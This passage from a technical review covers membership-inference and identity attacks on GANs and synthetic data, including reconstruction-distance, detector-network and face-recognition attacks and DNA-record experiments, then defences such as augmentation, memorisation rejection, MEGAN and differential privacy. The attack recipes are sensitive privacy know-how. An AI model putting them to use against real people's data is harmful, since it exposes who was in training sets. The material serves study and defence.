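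However, a generator released without its discriminator can leak more about the training set than the discriminator attack detects. In experiments by Chen, Yu and colleagues, the discriminator attack on a VAE-GAN scored 0.61, while an attack that used the generator's parameters scored 0.76. That generator also learned to rebuild its training images directly, so it could retain information about them that was not reflected in the discriminator's scores.

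## What can be learned from generated images alone?

Someone who has only the generator, or only a collection of its images, can still test whether its images come closer to a particular photograph than they would if the generator had never trained on that photograph. These tests usually identify training images much less reliably than attacks that use the discriminator, unless the training set is small.

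### Four levels of access

In *GAN-Leaks*, Chen and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can be in:

1. The attacker has generated images but can't choose which ones (full black-box access).
2. The attacker can also choose latent vectors and see the image that each one produces (partial black-box access).
3. The attacker has the generator's parameters (white-box access).
4. The attacker has the discriminator as well.

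The attacks for the first three positions all use the reconstruction distance, which is how close the generator can come to a candidate image. An attacker with generated images alone collects about 20,000 of them and takes the one nearest to the candidate. An attacker who can choose latent vectors searches for one that gives a closer match. An attacker who has the generator's parameters can follow gradients, as in latent recovery, to find closer matches with less computation.

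The attack assumes that images the generator is more likely to produce are more likely to be training images. But some images are easy for any generator. A plain portrait on a grey background will have a small reconstruction distance whether or not the GAN trained on it. Chen and colleagues therefore train a reference GAN on other images of the same kind and subtract its distance:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x) = L(x, G_{\text{target}}) - L(x, G_{\text{reference}})$$

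Here $L(x, G)$ is the distance from the candidate $x$ to the closest image the attacker can find from generator $G$. Suppose the plain portrait has a distance of 0.02 with both generators, and a face in a patterned hat has 0.08 with the target and 0.12 with the reference. The portrait seems more likely to be a training image if the attacker uses only the target distances. Subtracting the reference distances gives 0 for the portrait and −0.04 for the face in the hat, so the face in the hat then seems more likely.

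With white-box access, the correction raised the score against Progressive GAN from 0.59 to 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The white-box score stayed at 0.55 against DCGAN and fell from 0.99 to 0.96 against a GAN trained on 64 medical records, although Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

### How much the missing discriminator matters

The size of the training set has a large effect. The table shows uncorrected scores for Progressive GAN on celebrity faces.

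| Training faces | Generated images only | Generator's parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

An attacker can infer membership from the generator's output alone when the training set has 512 faces, but that output is almost useless for this attack when the set has 20,000. Chen and colleagues warn that membership is highly likely to leak from training sets of fewer than 10,000 images. That seems too strong for an attacker who has only generated images, given the score of 0.58 with 4,096 training images.

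They also compared all four positions for GANs trained on 20,000 faces, using the correction in the first three. The discriminator scores come from the attack by Hayes and colleagues.

| Model | Images only | Choice of latent vectors | Generator's parameters | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
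| DCGAN | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| VAE-GAN | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Attackers usually do best with access to the discriminator, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its being trained explicitly to separate training images from generated ones. The exception is VAE-GAN, which also learns to reconstruct its training images. Access to the discriminator helped even more against a Wasserstein GAN trained on 8,192 medical records, where the attack scored 0.98 with the discriminator, 0.59 with the generator's parameters and 0.56 with generated records.

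Collecting more generated images does little to make up for this. Against Progressive GAN, increasing their number from 64 to 100,000 raised the score only from 0.51 to 0.55.

The scores in the second table appear to come from GANs trained on every photograph of selected people, because their uncorrected versions match the results for that set-up. That set-up makes the attacker's task easier, since every non-member photograph shows someone the GAN has never trained on. When Chen and colleagues chose the training photographs at random instead, the uncorrected white-box score for Progressive GAN was 0.54 rather than 0.59. The attack may therefore partly detect whether the GAN trained on a person, rather than on a particular photograph.

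### Training a network to detect generated data

A distance measure compares two images by a fixed rule. In *Black-Box Training Data Identification in GANs via Detector Networks*, Olagoke, Vadhan and Neel (2023) instead train a network to find the useful differences. The attacker needs generated images and fresh real images from the same source as the training data. The network, called the detector, learns to score generated images as 1 and fresh real images as 0. The attacker then uses it to score the candidate image, and a high score is evidence that the candidate was in the training set.

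It may seem odd to look for real training data with a detector of generated data. The idea is that the generator's output leans towards its training set, so whatever distinguishes generated samples from fresh ones may also distinguish training samples from fresh ones. Olagoke and colleagues prove that this works for a generator that copies a training sample with probability $\beta$ and otherwise produces a perfect new one:

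$$p_g(x) = \beta\, p_{\text{train}}(x) + (1 - \beta)\, p_{\text{data}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{train}}$ is the empirical distribution. The best possible detector gives $x$ the score $p_g(x)/(p_g(x) + p_{\text{data}}(x))$, which rises with the ratio

$$\frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} = \beta\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} + 1 - \beta$$

So the detector ranks candidates by $p_{\text{train}}/p_{\text{data}}$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other ranking finds more members at the same false-positive rate (FPR).

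For example, suppose there are a million equally common images, and a GAN trained on 1,000 of them copies a training image 10% of the time. The best possible detector gives each training image a score of 0.99 and every other image 0.47. An attacker who could train a perfect detector could therefore identify every training image, even if copying were fairly rare.

Real GANs do not fit this description well. If a share $1 - \beta$ of the output were perfect new samples, no detector could distinguish them from real data, so detector accuracy could not exceed $(1 + \beta)/2$. In the experiments with DNA data, the detectors were 93% to 99.9% accurate. For the theorem to apply, those GANs would have had to copy at least 86% of the time, but Olagoke and colleagues found no copies. The detectors must have relied largely on flaws in the generated data, which are not evidence of membership. Olagoke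 and colleagues call the assumption strong and regard the theorem mainly as an explanation of why the attack beats guessing.

### DNA records and small images

The DNA data came from two research databases, and the GANs trained on either 3,000 people from 1000 Genomes or 6,500 from dbGaP. Each record lists a person's variants at 805, 5,000 or 10,000 positions where DNA commonly differs between people. The table shows the true-positive rate (TPR) at an FPR of 1%, averaged over 11 training runs. Guessing would give a TPR of 1%. The distance attack compares a record's distance from the nearest generated record with its distance from the nearest fresh record. The extended detector uses such distances as additional inputs.

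| GAN and database | DNA positions | Distance attack | Detector | Extended detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, 1000 Genomes | 805 | 7.8% | 1.9% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary GAN, 1000 Genomes | 5,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary GAN, 1000 Genomes | 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP | 805 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP | 5,000 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Wasserstein GAN, dbGaP | 10,000 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 6.1% |

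Every detector result is better than guessing, but the attack identifies few people reliably. At the best detector result, a TPR of 6.4%, about 42% of the people the attacker picks would be members if members made up 10% of the pool. Olagoke and colleagues also report a TPR of 1.6% at an FPR of 0.1%, which is 16 times the rate of guessing. That figure is less certain because the 1000 Genomes tests used only 500 non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to half a false positive. The dbGaP tests were of a similar size.

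Results for images were weaker. Olagoke and colleagues trained four GANs on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 9,000 others to train several kinds of detector, which left 1,000 images as non-members for the test. The best result was a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 1%, against BigGAN. The test probably also had 1,000 members. If so, the detector found about 22 of them, and guessing would have found about 10. This was the best of many combinations of attack and GAN, so part of the difference may be luck. Overall, the attacks were barely better than chance at ranking members above non-members.

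### Membership without a copied record

To check whether the DNA results came from simple copying, Olagoke and colleagues generated at least a million records and compared each with the training set. None matched a training record at every position, so the GANs leaked information about who was in the training set without reproducing anyone's whole record. This does not rule out all copying, because the check would have missed a near-copy that differed at one position.

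One of the attacks in the same study uses only averages, so it can reveal membership even when no generated record is a near-copy of a training record. The attacker calculates how common each variant is among the generated records and among fresh ones. If 30.5% of generated records and 30% of fresh ones have a certain variant, a person who has it fits the generated data very slightly better. One such difference is too small to be useful alone, but the attack adds up the differences across all positions in a record. For the dbGaP GAN with 10,000 positions, it had a TPR of 2.7% at an FPR of 1%. An earlier version, used on published averages of real DNA data, led the US National Institutes of Health to restrict access to such averages for a time.

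Olagoke and colleagues say that their GANs did not overfit. They base this on the search for exact copies and on plots in which generated and training records had a similar overall structure. Neither test compares training records with held-out ones, so the experiment shows that the GANs leaked information without copying whole records, but not that they did so without overfitting.

### Was any photograph of this person used?

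People may care less about whether a GAN trained on one exact photograph than about whether it trained on any photograph of them. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists. Identity Membership Attacks Against GAN Generated Faces*, designed an attack to answer this second question:

1. List people who might be in the training set, and collect photographs of them that the GAN did not train on.
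2. Train a face-recognition network on these photographs to identify the people on the list.
3. Generate twice as many faces as there are names on the list, and let the network assign each face to a person.
4. Flag everyone who receives more than 20 faces, ten times the average.

The attacker needs only generated images and does not have to know how many people on the list were in the training set. In the main experiment, the list had 8,631 names, so the attacker generated 17,262 faces. The recognition network identified real photographs correctly 86.1% of the time. The list included everyone in the training set, which favours the attacker.

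The table shows the results for StyleGAN. In the first four rows, each person in the training set had between 330 and 370 photographs. In the last row, 80 people had 300 photographs each and 2,000 others had 20 each, and the results are for those 80.

| People in the training set | One person's share of the training photographs | Flags that were correct | Training people found | Correct flags by guessing |
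|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3% | 24.6% | 56.7% | 0.3% |
| 111 | 0.90% | 69.5% | 36.9% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 0.45% | 75.5% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| 880 | 0.11% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| 80 among 2,080 | 0.47% | 56.2% | 22.5% | 0.9% |

With 111 people in the training set, the attack flagged 59 people, 41 of whom were in the training set. The set contained 40,000 photographs, twice as many as the largest set of faces in *GAN-Leaks*, where attacks on single photographs using only generated images had almost failed.

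Webster and colleagues conclude that a varied training set does not protect people who appear in it unusually often. The last row supports this, because the attack found 18 of the 80 over-represented people even though the training set contained 2,000 others. Each of the 80 made up 0.47% of the photographs, and the attack found them about as often as it found people in the row for 220, who each had a similar share. A person's share of the training set therefore seems to matter more than the total number of people.

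The poor result for 880 people is partly due to the threshold. Even if StyleGAN had produced only those 880 people, each equally often, each would have appeared about 20 times among 17,262 faces, and the attack would have missed about half of them. But lowering the threshold to two faces hardly helped. The attack found 31% of the people in the training set, but only 12.5% of its flags were correct, compared with 10.2% by guessing.

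### When a resemblance proves little

A face-recognition network that must choose from a list of people will assign every generated face to one of them, even if it isn't a real person's face. When the training set contained 30 people, 52 of the 69 people flagged were not in it. Someone who finds a generated face that looks like them therefore can't conclude that the GAN was trained on their photographs.

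Searching a larger collection makes it more likely that a close match will turn up by chance. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six collections of synthetic faces with the photographs used to train their generators and reported examples of leakage in each. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search with nine collections and five face recognition networks, but also searched photographs that the generators had never used. They counted two faces as a match if they were more similar than 99.9% of pairs of faces from different people.

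At least 99.9% of the synthetic faces matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,000 photographs, even when neither the generator nor the system that supplied its identities had used that collection. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this "phantom leakage". The size of the collection helps to explain it. If one in 1,000 comparisons between different people gives a false match, comparing one face with 494,000 photographs should give about 494. The match rate also depends on which network compares the faces. For the same synthetic collection and set of real photographs, one network found matches for 0.3% of the synthetic faces and another for 97.4%.

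They propose comparing synthetic faces with the natural similarity between strangers, in a variant of the data-copying test by Meehan and colleagues:

$$\text{SO} = 100 \times \Pr(s_{\text{synthetic}} > s_{\text{real}})$$

Here $s_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the similarity between a random synthetic face and the most similar real photograph, and $s_{\text{real}}$ is the similarity between a random real photograph and the most similar photograph of someone else. A score of 50 means synthetic faces are no more similar to real people than different real people are to each other, and a higher score indicates leakage. To test for leakage of identities rather than images, Borsukiewicz and colleagues first average the features of all the images of each person, real or synthetic.

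SFace2 and IDNet, two collections made with versions of StyleGAN2, scored 68.5 and 57.1 for identities, but 29.7 and 26.1 for single images. The synthetic people were unusually close to real people, even though the individual pictures were not unusually close to training photographs. IDNet's result is weak evidence, because another collection scored 47.6 against photographs it had never used. Both generators also received people's names as labels during training, so they learned explicitly to produce particular people, and a GAN trained without such labels might reveal less.

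CemiFace, a collection made with a diffusion model, had the highest identity score, 93.3. Five of the 55 images of each synthetic person turned out to be copies of real photographs. Without those five, the identity score was still about 89, and the score for single images fell from 53.7 to about 49.

### Copying an image, revealing an identity and revealing membership

These experiments measure different kinds of disclosure, and they differ most in what an outsider must already have.

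| Disclosure | What the outsider learns | What the outsider needs besides generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an image | What a training image shows | Nothing to see it, but the original to confirm that it is a copy |
| Revealing an identity | That the GAN trained on photographs of a certain person | Other photographs of that person |
| Revealing membership | That the GAN trained on a particular record | The record itself |

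An exact copy of a training portrait shows the picture to people who have never seen it, and anyone who recognises the person or has the original can infer who it shows or that it was used in training. Identity and membership in the training set can also be revealed without a copy. A generator can produce a recognisable person in a pose that no training photograph shows, and the DNA experiments revealed membership without reproducing a whole record. Finding no copied images is therefore not evidence against either kind of disclosure.

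*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also distinguishes reconstructing whole records from membership inference. It adds attribute inference, in which someone who knows part of a record works out the rest. With a medical scan, for example, someone who knows the patient's age and sex might infer a diagnosis.

### Leakage that tests for overfitting can miss

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) examines a common privacy test for synthetic tables. Like the data-copying test by Meehan and colleagues, the test checks whether synthetic records are closer to the training records than held-out records are.

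In Yao and colleagues' experiments with older types of generator, the most exposed record was in US census data used to train a GAN. It belonged to the only person in the collection whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when the GAN trained on the record, and in none when it didn't. An attack on the record scored 0.94. All the datasets passed the distance test, because one value among 15 hardly affects the distance between records. The synthetic records that revealed the person were not the ones closest to the original. A rare implant on a chest X-ray might reveal a patient in the same way, but Yao and colleagues tested only tables.

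The attack by Yao and colleagues is demanding because it uses shadow models, which *ReMIA* (2026) describes as the basis of the best current attacks on synthetic data generators. The attacker trains many copies of the generator on similar data, half of them with the target record and half without, and then trains a classifier to tell the two groups' outputs apart. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models for each target.

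Image classifiers can also expose unusual training images. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with measures against overfitting, and a membership attack on it still scored 0.56. The most exposed training images were mostly outliers in their category, such as a cat behind a red net. Khalil and colleagues describe the classifier as not overfitted, but it labelled 99.85% of training images and 91.78% of test images correctly, a gap of about eight percentage points. In another experiment, with shopping records, stronger measures reduced the gap to about two points and the attack's score to 0.51. The results suggest that classifiers that generalise fairly well can expose outliers, but they don't show that leakage is unrelated to overfitting. They also need to be confirmed for generators.

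*Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* is more reassuring, concluding that such models preserve privacy. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that leakage fell steeply as training sets grew. But an average can hide a few patients who are easy to identify. Yao and colleagues attacked all 1,000 training records separately in one experiment, which used a statistical model rather than a GAN. The attack scored below 0.6 for 800 of the records and at least 0.8 for 54, although every synthetic dataset had passed the distance test.

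## What reduces overfitting and leakage, and at what cost?

A remedy may aim to stop the discriminator from overfitting, the generator from copying, or outsiders from working out who was in the training set. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. For example, randomly altering the images greatly reduces discriminator overfitting, but in two comparisons the GAN that did this stayed closest to its training images or copied the most of them.

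### Why alterations must reach both networks

Developers of image classifiers usually reduce overfitting with augmentation, which means randomly shifting, recolouring or altering an image in some other way each time the network receives it. A shifted picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the label stays correct. But in a GAN, the generator learns to imitate whatever the discriminator treats as real, including the alterations.

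Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of adding augmentation to BigGAN on the full CIFAR-10 training set. They shifted images by up to an eighth of their size, covered a random square half the image's size, and changed the colours. The table shows FID, where lower is better.

| What the training program alters | Shifts only | Shifts and squares | Shifts, squares and colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.59 | 9.59 | 9.59 |
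| Real images only | 19.16 | 37.95 | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, but only when training the discriminator | 100.13 | 114.14 | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, when training either network | 9.04 | 8.70 | 8.59 |

When the program altered only the real images, the generator learned to produce images with holes and unnatural colours. Perfect, unaltered images would have scored badly, because the discriminator never received an unaltered real image.

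Altering both real and generated images only when training the discriminator worked even worse. The discriminator classified more than 90% of altered images correctly but recognised fewer than 10% of unaltered generated images as generated. The generator trained on the discriminator's scores for unaltered images, so it could fool the discriminator without improving.

The solution is to alter the generated images during the generator's updates too. The gradient then has to pass from the score back through the alteration to the generated pixels. This works only if the alteration is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a pixel causes a calculable change in the altered image. Brightening an image by 20%, for instance, multiplies the gradient by 1.2. Rounding every pixel to black or white would block the gradient, because a small change to a pixel would usually leave the rounded image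 unchanged.

With DiffAugment, a method from Zhao and colleagues, stronger alterations to the images generally lowered the discriminator's training accuracy and raised its validation accuracy, as expected if it memorised less. The benefit was largest with little data. On ImageNet, FID improved from 7.62 to 6.80 with all the training images and from 25.37 to 13.28 with a quarter of them.

Other ways of restraining the discriminator helped less than DiffAugment. With a tenth of CIFAR-10, narrowing both of BigGAN's networks improved FID from 39.78 to 29.02 at best, while a narrow BigGAN with DiffAugment reached 21.57. For StyleGAN2, a much stronger penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's score improved FID from 34.05 to 26.87, while DiffAugment lowered it to 14.50.

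### When an alteration leaks into the output

Karras and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time and worked out when the generator will imitate the alterations despite this precaution. An alteration is safe if one could, in principle, recover the distribution of the original images from the distribution of the altered ones, even if individual images can't be restored. For example, replacing 90% of images with black squares is safe because one could ignore the black squares and study the rest.

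Random rotation shows how an alteration can fail. Suppose all real images are upright, and a share $g$ of the generated ones are. With probability $p$, the training program turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, each equally likely. The shares of upright images are then

$$\text{real: } (1-p) + \frac{p}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{generated: } (1-p)\,g + \frac{p}{4}$$

and the difference between them is $(1-p)(1-g)$. If the program always rotates ($p = 1$), the difference is zero whatever the generator does, so the generator has no reason to keep its images upright. If $p$ is below 1, the difference disappears only when every generated image is upright.

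The difference can still be too small to be useful. If half of the generated images are upright, the difference is 25 percentage points at $p = 0.5$ but only 2.5 at $p = 0.95$. In Karras and colleagues' experiments, generated images always had the right orientation when $p$ was below about 0.85. They conclude that leaks are unlikely in practice if $p$ stays below 0.8.

Balanced consistency regularisation, an extension of the penalty that Zhang and colleagues used, leaks. It applies the penalty to generated images as well as real ones, so the discriminator learns to ignore the alterations and the generator can produce altered images without increasing its loss. When Karras and colleagues used it with small shifts, the generated faces were no longer properly centred.

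### Adjusting the strength during training

How strongly the images should be altered depends on the amount of data. With 2,000 faces, Karras and colleagues got the best results from strong alterations, and most of the benefit came from shifts, rotations and other geometric changes. With 140,000 images (70,000 faces and their mirror images), every kind of alteration made the results worse. Strong alterations also slow training.

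Karras and colleagues therefore adjust the strength automatically, a method they call adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA):

1. Start with $p = 0$, so that the discriminator receives unaltered images.
2. After every four batches, or 256 images, calculate $r_t$, which rises as more training images get positive scores.
3. If $r_t$ is above the target of 0.6, raise $p$ by a small fixed amount. If it is below the target, lower $p$ by the same amount, but never below 0.

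If $p$ can rise from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images, each step is about 0.0005. Even a low $p$ can affect most images, because the program decides separately whether to apply each alteration. With all 18 alterations that Karras and colleagues considered, a $p$ of 0.1 would leave only about 15% of images unaltered.

ADA produced better images than the best fixed augmentation strength, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later. Training on faces no longer diverged at any of the dataset sizes tested, and the generator's gradients stayed detailed. ADA also lowered the record FID on CIFAR-10 from 5.59 to 2.42.

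The loop can still push $p$ too high. With 2,000 faces, it ended up altering almost every image, which is beyond the safe range, and FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5. The loop may also raise $p$ unnecessarily, because $r_t$ can be high without any memorising.

Two other methods keep the discriminator from becoming too confident without altering any images. Adaptive pseudo augmentation, from Jiang and colleagues' *Deceive D*, presents some generated images to the discriminator as real, and does so more often as the discriminator gets better at telling the two groups apart. LeCam regularisation, from Tseng and colleagues (2021), keeps running averages of the discriminator's scores for real and generated images. It penalises the discriminator when a real image's score moves far from the average for generated images, or when a generated image's score moves far from the average for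 real ones. Both methods limit the distance between the scores of real and generated images, so neither directly targets the gap between training images and unseen ones.

### Results on very small collections

In their 2025 survey, De Mitri and colleagues tested DiffAugment and ADA on subsets of several collections. The table shows FID.

| Model and images | Training images | No augmentation | DiffAugment | ADA |
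|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, faces | 119 | 207.9 | 53.8 | 37.7 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1,127 | 184.0 | 42.8 | 16.7 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 19,451 | 18.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| StyleGAN2, scenes | 120 | 274.1 | 250.9 | 234.0 |
| StyleGAN2, scenes | 1,200 | 90.6 | 62.9 | 59.8 |
| StyleGAN2, scenes | 14,735 | 21.1 | 16.2 | 16.1 |
| BigGAN, faces | 119 | 279.0 | 390.6 | not tested |
| BigGAN, faces | 1,127 | 220.3 | 130.7 | not tested |

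Augmentation helped in every case except BigGAN with 119 faces, where it made FID much worse. It helped far more with faces than with scenes, perhaps because faces are all composed similarly. The large improvements in FID overstate the quality of the results. With 119 faces, StyleGAN2 still suffered from mode collapse under both methods, and with 1,127 the generated faces were noticeably distorted. De Mitri and colleagues conclude that augmentation is of limited use when data are very scarce.

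Zhao and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on only 100 portraits of Barack Obama, and DiffAugment improved FID from 80.20 to 46.87. When they instead started from a GAN already trained on 70,000 other faces and kept the first layers of its discriminator fixed, FID was 41.87 without DiffAugment and 35.75 with it.

Zhao and colleagues calculated FID against the 100 training portraits, which rewards copying, so these scores do not show that the generator learned to produce new portraits. Smooth interpolation, which they regard as a sign of little overfitting, is weak evidence when the collection is this small and uniform.

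### Discarding generated images that are too close

Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, target the generator directly. Their method stops training the generator on images that are already very close to a training image. They measure closeness by the angle between the two images' Inception features:

$$d(x) = \min_{x'} \left(1 - \cos\left(f(x), f(x')\right)\right)$$

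Here $f(x)$ stands for the features of the generated image $x$, and $x'$ runs through all the training images. The distance is 0 when the features point in exactly the same direction. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Update the discriminator in the usual way, using all the generated images.
2. Generate an image for the generator's update and calculate its distance $d$.
3. If $d$ is below a threshold $\tau$, discard the image and draw another latent vector. Repeat until an image passes.
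4. Update the generator using the image that passed.

The reasoning is that closeness to the training set indicates quality only up to a point. Bai and colleagues sorted BigGAN's pictures of horses by their distance from the training set. Closer pictures looked better overall, but quality did not visibly differ among the closest fifth. Moving those pictures even closer would make them more like copies without improving them.

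Bai and colleagues measured memorisation with Meehan and colleagues' data-copying test, in which a score below zero means that generated images are closer to the training images than held-out images are. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold to 0.13 reduced BigGAN's memorisation with almost no effect on FID. Higher thresholds reduced memorisation further but made the images worse. At 0.16, the score was still slightly negative.

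The improvement also appeared when Bai and colleagues measured closeness with the features of other networks, so it does not seem to be an artefact of the chosen distance. The reduction was largest in the categories BigGAN had memorised most, and categories without memorisation hardly changed. For held-out images, the researchers used a newer collection called CIFAR-10.1, because CIFAR-10's own test set contains many near-duplicates of training images, which makes memorisation look less serious.

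The main drawback is that comparing each generated image with the whole training set made training take up to twice as long. A developer also has to choose $\tau$. Bai and colleagues suggest starting from the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which is 0.15 for CIFAR-10. That value is slightly above the point where image quality began to suffer, so it still needs some adjustment.

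Rejection reduces memorisation but does not rule it out. A discarded image has no influence on the generator's update, so it moves the generator neither towards the training image nor away from it. The finished generator runs without rejection, so it can still produce a near-copy. The discriminator's training does not change, so there is no reason to expect this method to protect against an attacker who has the discriminator.

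### Does augmentation also reduce leakage?

Augmentation should make the discriminator attack by Hayes and colleagues less successful, because it narrows the gap between the discriminator's scores on training and unseen images. How much it helps is uncertain. The discriminator may have memorised the altered images it was trained on, in which case an attacker could alter a candidate image in many random ways and average the scores.

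The available evidence links discriminator augmentation to more copying by the generator. Bai and colleagues compared three GANs on CIFAR-10 and found the most memorisation in BigGAN with DiffAugment, more than in BigGAN without it. Carlini and colleagues searched the output of five GANs for copies of training images and found that StyleGAN2 with ADA had reproduced the most.

Bai and colleagues conclude that augmentation is ineffective against memorisation by the generator. Their comparison does not show that augmentation causes memorisation, because the GAN with DiffAugment also produced the best images. Distorted images are far from every training image, which raises the test's score, so a GAN that produces fewer of them scores lower even if it copies no more. Carlini and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation either, because the GANs differed in many other ways.

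All this evidence on leakage is indirect. A direct test would be to train the same GAN on the same images with and without augmentation, then attack both the discriminators and the generators. It would also help to compare versions with similar FIDs, so that better image quality could not explain a difference.

### Dropout and simpler discriminators

Hayes and colleagues tested two general methods for reducing overfitting, dropout and weight normalisation, against their own discriminator attack. They set dropout to switch off half of the discriminator's connections at a time. Weight normalisation separates the length of each set of parameters from its direction, which is meant to make training easier. The table shows how much better than guessing the attack was on photographs of the people who appear most often in their face collection.

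| Defence | Ten most frequent people | 500 most frequent people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% |
| Weight normalisation | 88% | 46% |
| Dropout | 70% | 23% |

Weight normalisation hardly helped and often made training unstable. Dropout helped more, especially with 500 people, but the attack was still much more accurate than guessing. Dropout also slowed training, so the GAN needed more passes through the data to produce plausible images. Since the attack becomes more accurate with each pass, those extra passes could cancel out some of the protection.

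A simpler discriminator can also help. Shateri and colleagues trained three GANs on the same tenth of MNIST, with the same generator but different discriminators. The attack found 60.4% of the training digits with the discriminator that overfitted most, 54.4% with the next and 31.9% with the one that overfitted least, compared with 10% by guessing. The GAN whose discriminator overfitted most also produced some digits much more often than others, so reducing overfitting improved variety as well as privacy. This may not hold for harder images, since smaller discriminators made BigGAN's results on ImageNet worse.

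### Changing what the networks aim for

Shateri and colleagues also designed two GANs specifically to resist membership inference. In the maximum entropy GAN, or MEGAN, the discriminator trains as usual, but the generator no longer tries to get the highest possible scores. It tries to make the discriminator as uncertain as possible, by maximising the entropy of each score $D$:

$$H(D) = -D \log D - (1 - D)\log(1 - D)$$

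Entropy is highest, at about 0.69, when the score is 0.5. If a generated image scores 0.9, an ordinary generator learns to raise the score, while MEGAN's generator learns to lower it towards 0.5. In theory, both types of GAN reach their optimum when generated images are distributed like the training images. Shateri and colleagues argue that an overfitted discriminator makes very few errors, so keeping it uncertain limits overfitting. In their experiments, the scores of training and test digits overlapped almost completely around 0.5.

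The other design, MIMGAN, is meant to limit how much a generated image reveals about the training set. An additional network receives a generated image and predicts a randomly chosen training image from it, and the generator is penalised when the prediction is good. A setting called $\lambda$ controls the weight of this penalty. The theoretical justification is weak. Shateri and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the information that a generated image carries about the whole training set, but most of that bound is fixed for a given training set and grows with the number of images in it. Reducing the rest therefore guarantees very little, and they describe the method as heuristic.

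They compared both designs with an ordinary GAN, a differentially private one (DP-GAN) and PrivGAN. PrivGAN divides the training set into parts and trains a separate GAN on each. The generators also learn to stop a classifier from telling which of them produced an image, which discourages each from imitating its own part too closely. In the table, a successful defence lowers the attack's success rate to 10%, the rate for guessing. Classifier accuracy measures how useful the generated images are, so higher is better.

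| Model | Attack, MNIST | Classifier accuracy, MNIST | Attack, Fashion-MNIST | Classifier accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 59.2% | 96.9% | 44.5% | 81.0% |
| MEGAN | 12.1% | 94.2% | 12.2% | 77.2% |
| MIMGAN | 13.0% | 93.0% | 11.4% | 77.7% |
| PrivGAN | 12.2% | 77.5% | 13.0% | 67.1% |
| DP-GAN | 10.1% | 59.7% | 10.4% | 56.2% |

MEGAN and MIMGAN reduced the attack's success almost to the level of guessing and lowered classifier accuracy by no more than about four percentage points. MEGAN needs no extra parameters, while MIMGAN and PrivGAN have about twice as many as an ordinary GAN. PrivGAN is also a poor choice for small collections, because it divides the images among its GANs and leaves each with even less data.

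These results are promising, but they cover only attacks that use the discriminator's score. Shateri and colleagues also found that the score distributions for training and test images were close together for MEGAN and MIMGAN, which limits what any such attack can achieve. This doesn't rule out attacks that use the discriminator's internal values or the generator, and neither design comes with a privacy guarantee. The comparison with DP-GAN is hard to interpret because the results are reported without its $\varepsilon$, which determines how strong its protection is.

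### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training procedure produces. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Easy to Hard++*, give the standard definition. For any two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ by one image, and any set of possible outcomes $O$, a training procedure $M$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(S) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S') \in O] + \delta$$

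A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 10,000.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let $O$ be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to decide that a certain photograph was in the training set. The probability of that decision is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the photograph was in the set and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it wasn't. Therefore

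$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an FPR of 1%, no attack can have a TPR above about 2.7%, however much the attacker knows. In a pool where 10% of the images are members, at most about 23% of the attacker's picks would be correct. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor $e^\varepsilon$ is about 22,000, so the formula allows a TPR of 100%, although real attacks may have a much lower TPR.

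The usual way to achieve differential privacy is to add noise to the gradients during training:

1. Calculate a separate gradient for each training image in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed length $C$.
3. Average the gradients.
4. Add random noise to every number in the average, then update the network.

Suppose $C$ is 1 and a batch contains 500 images. One image can move the average gradient by at most 1/500, or 0.002. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every parameter's gradient makes it hard to tell whether that image was in the batch. But if all 500 gradients point in the same direction, their average can have a length of 1, so the network can still learn what the images have in common.

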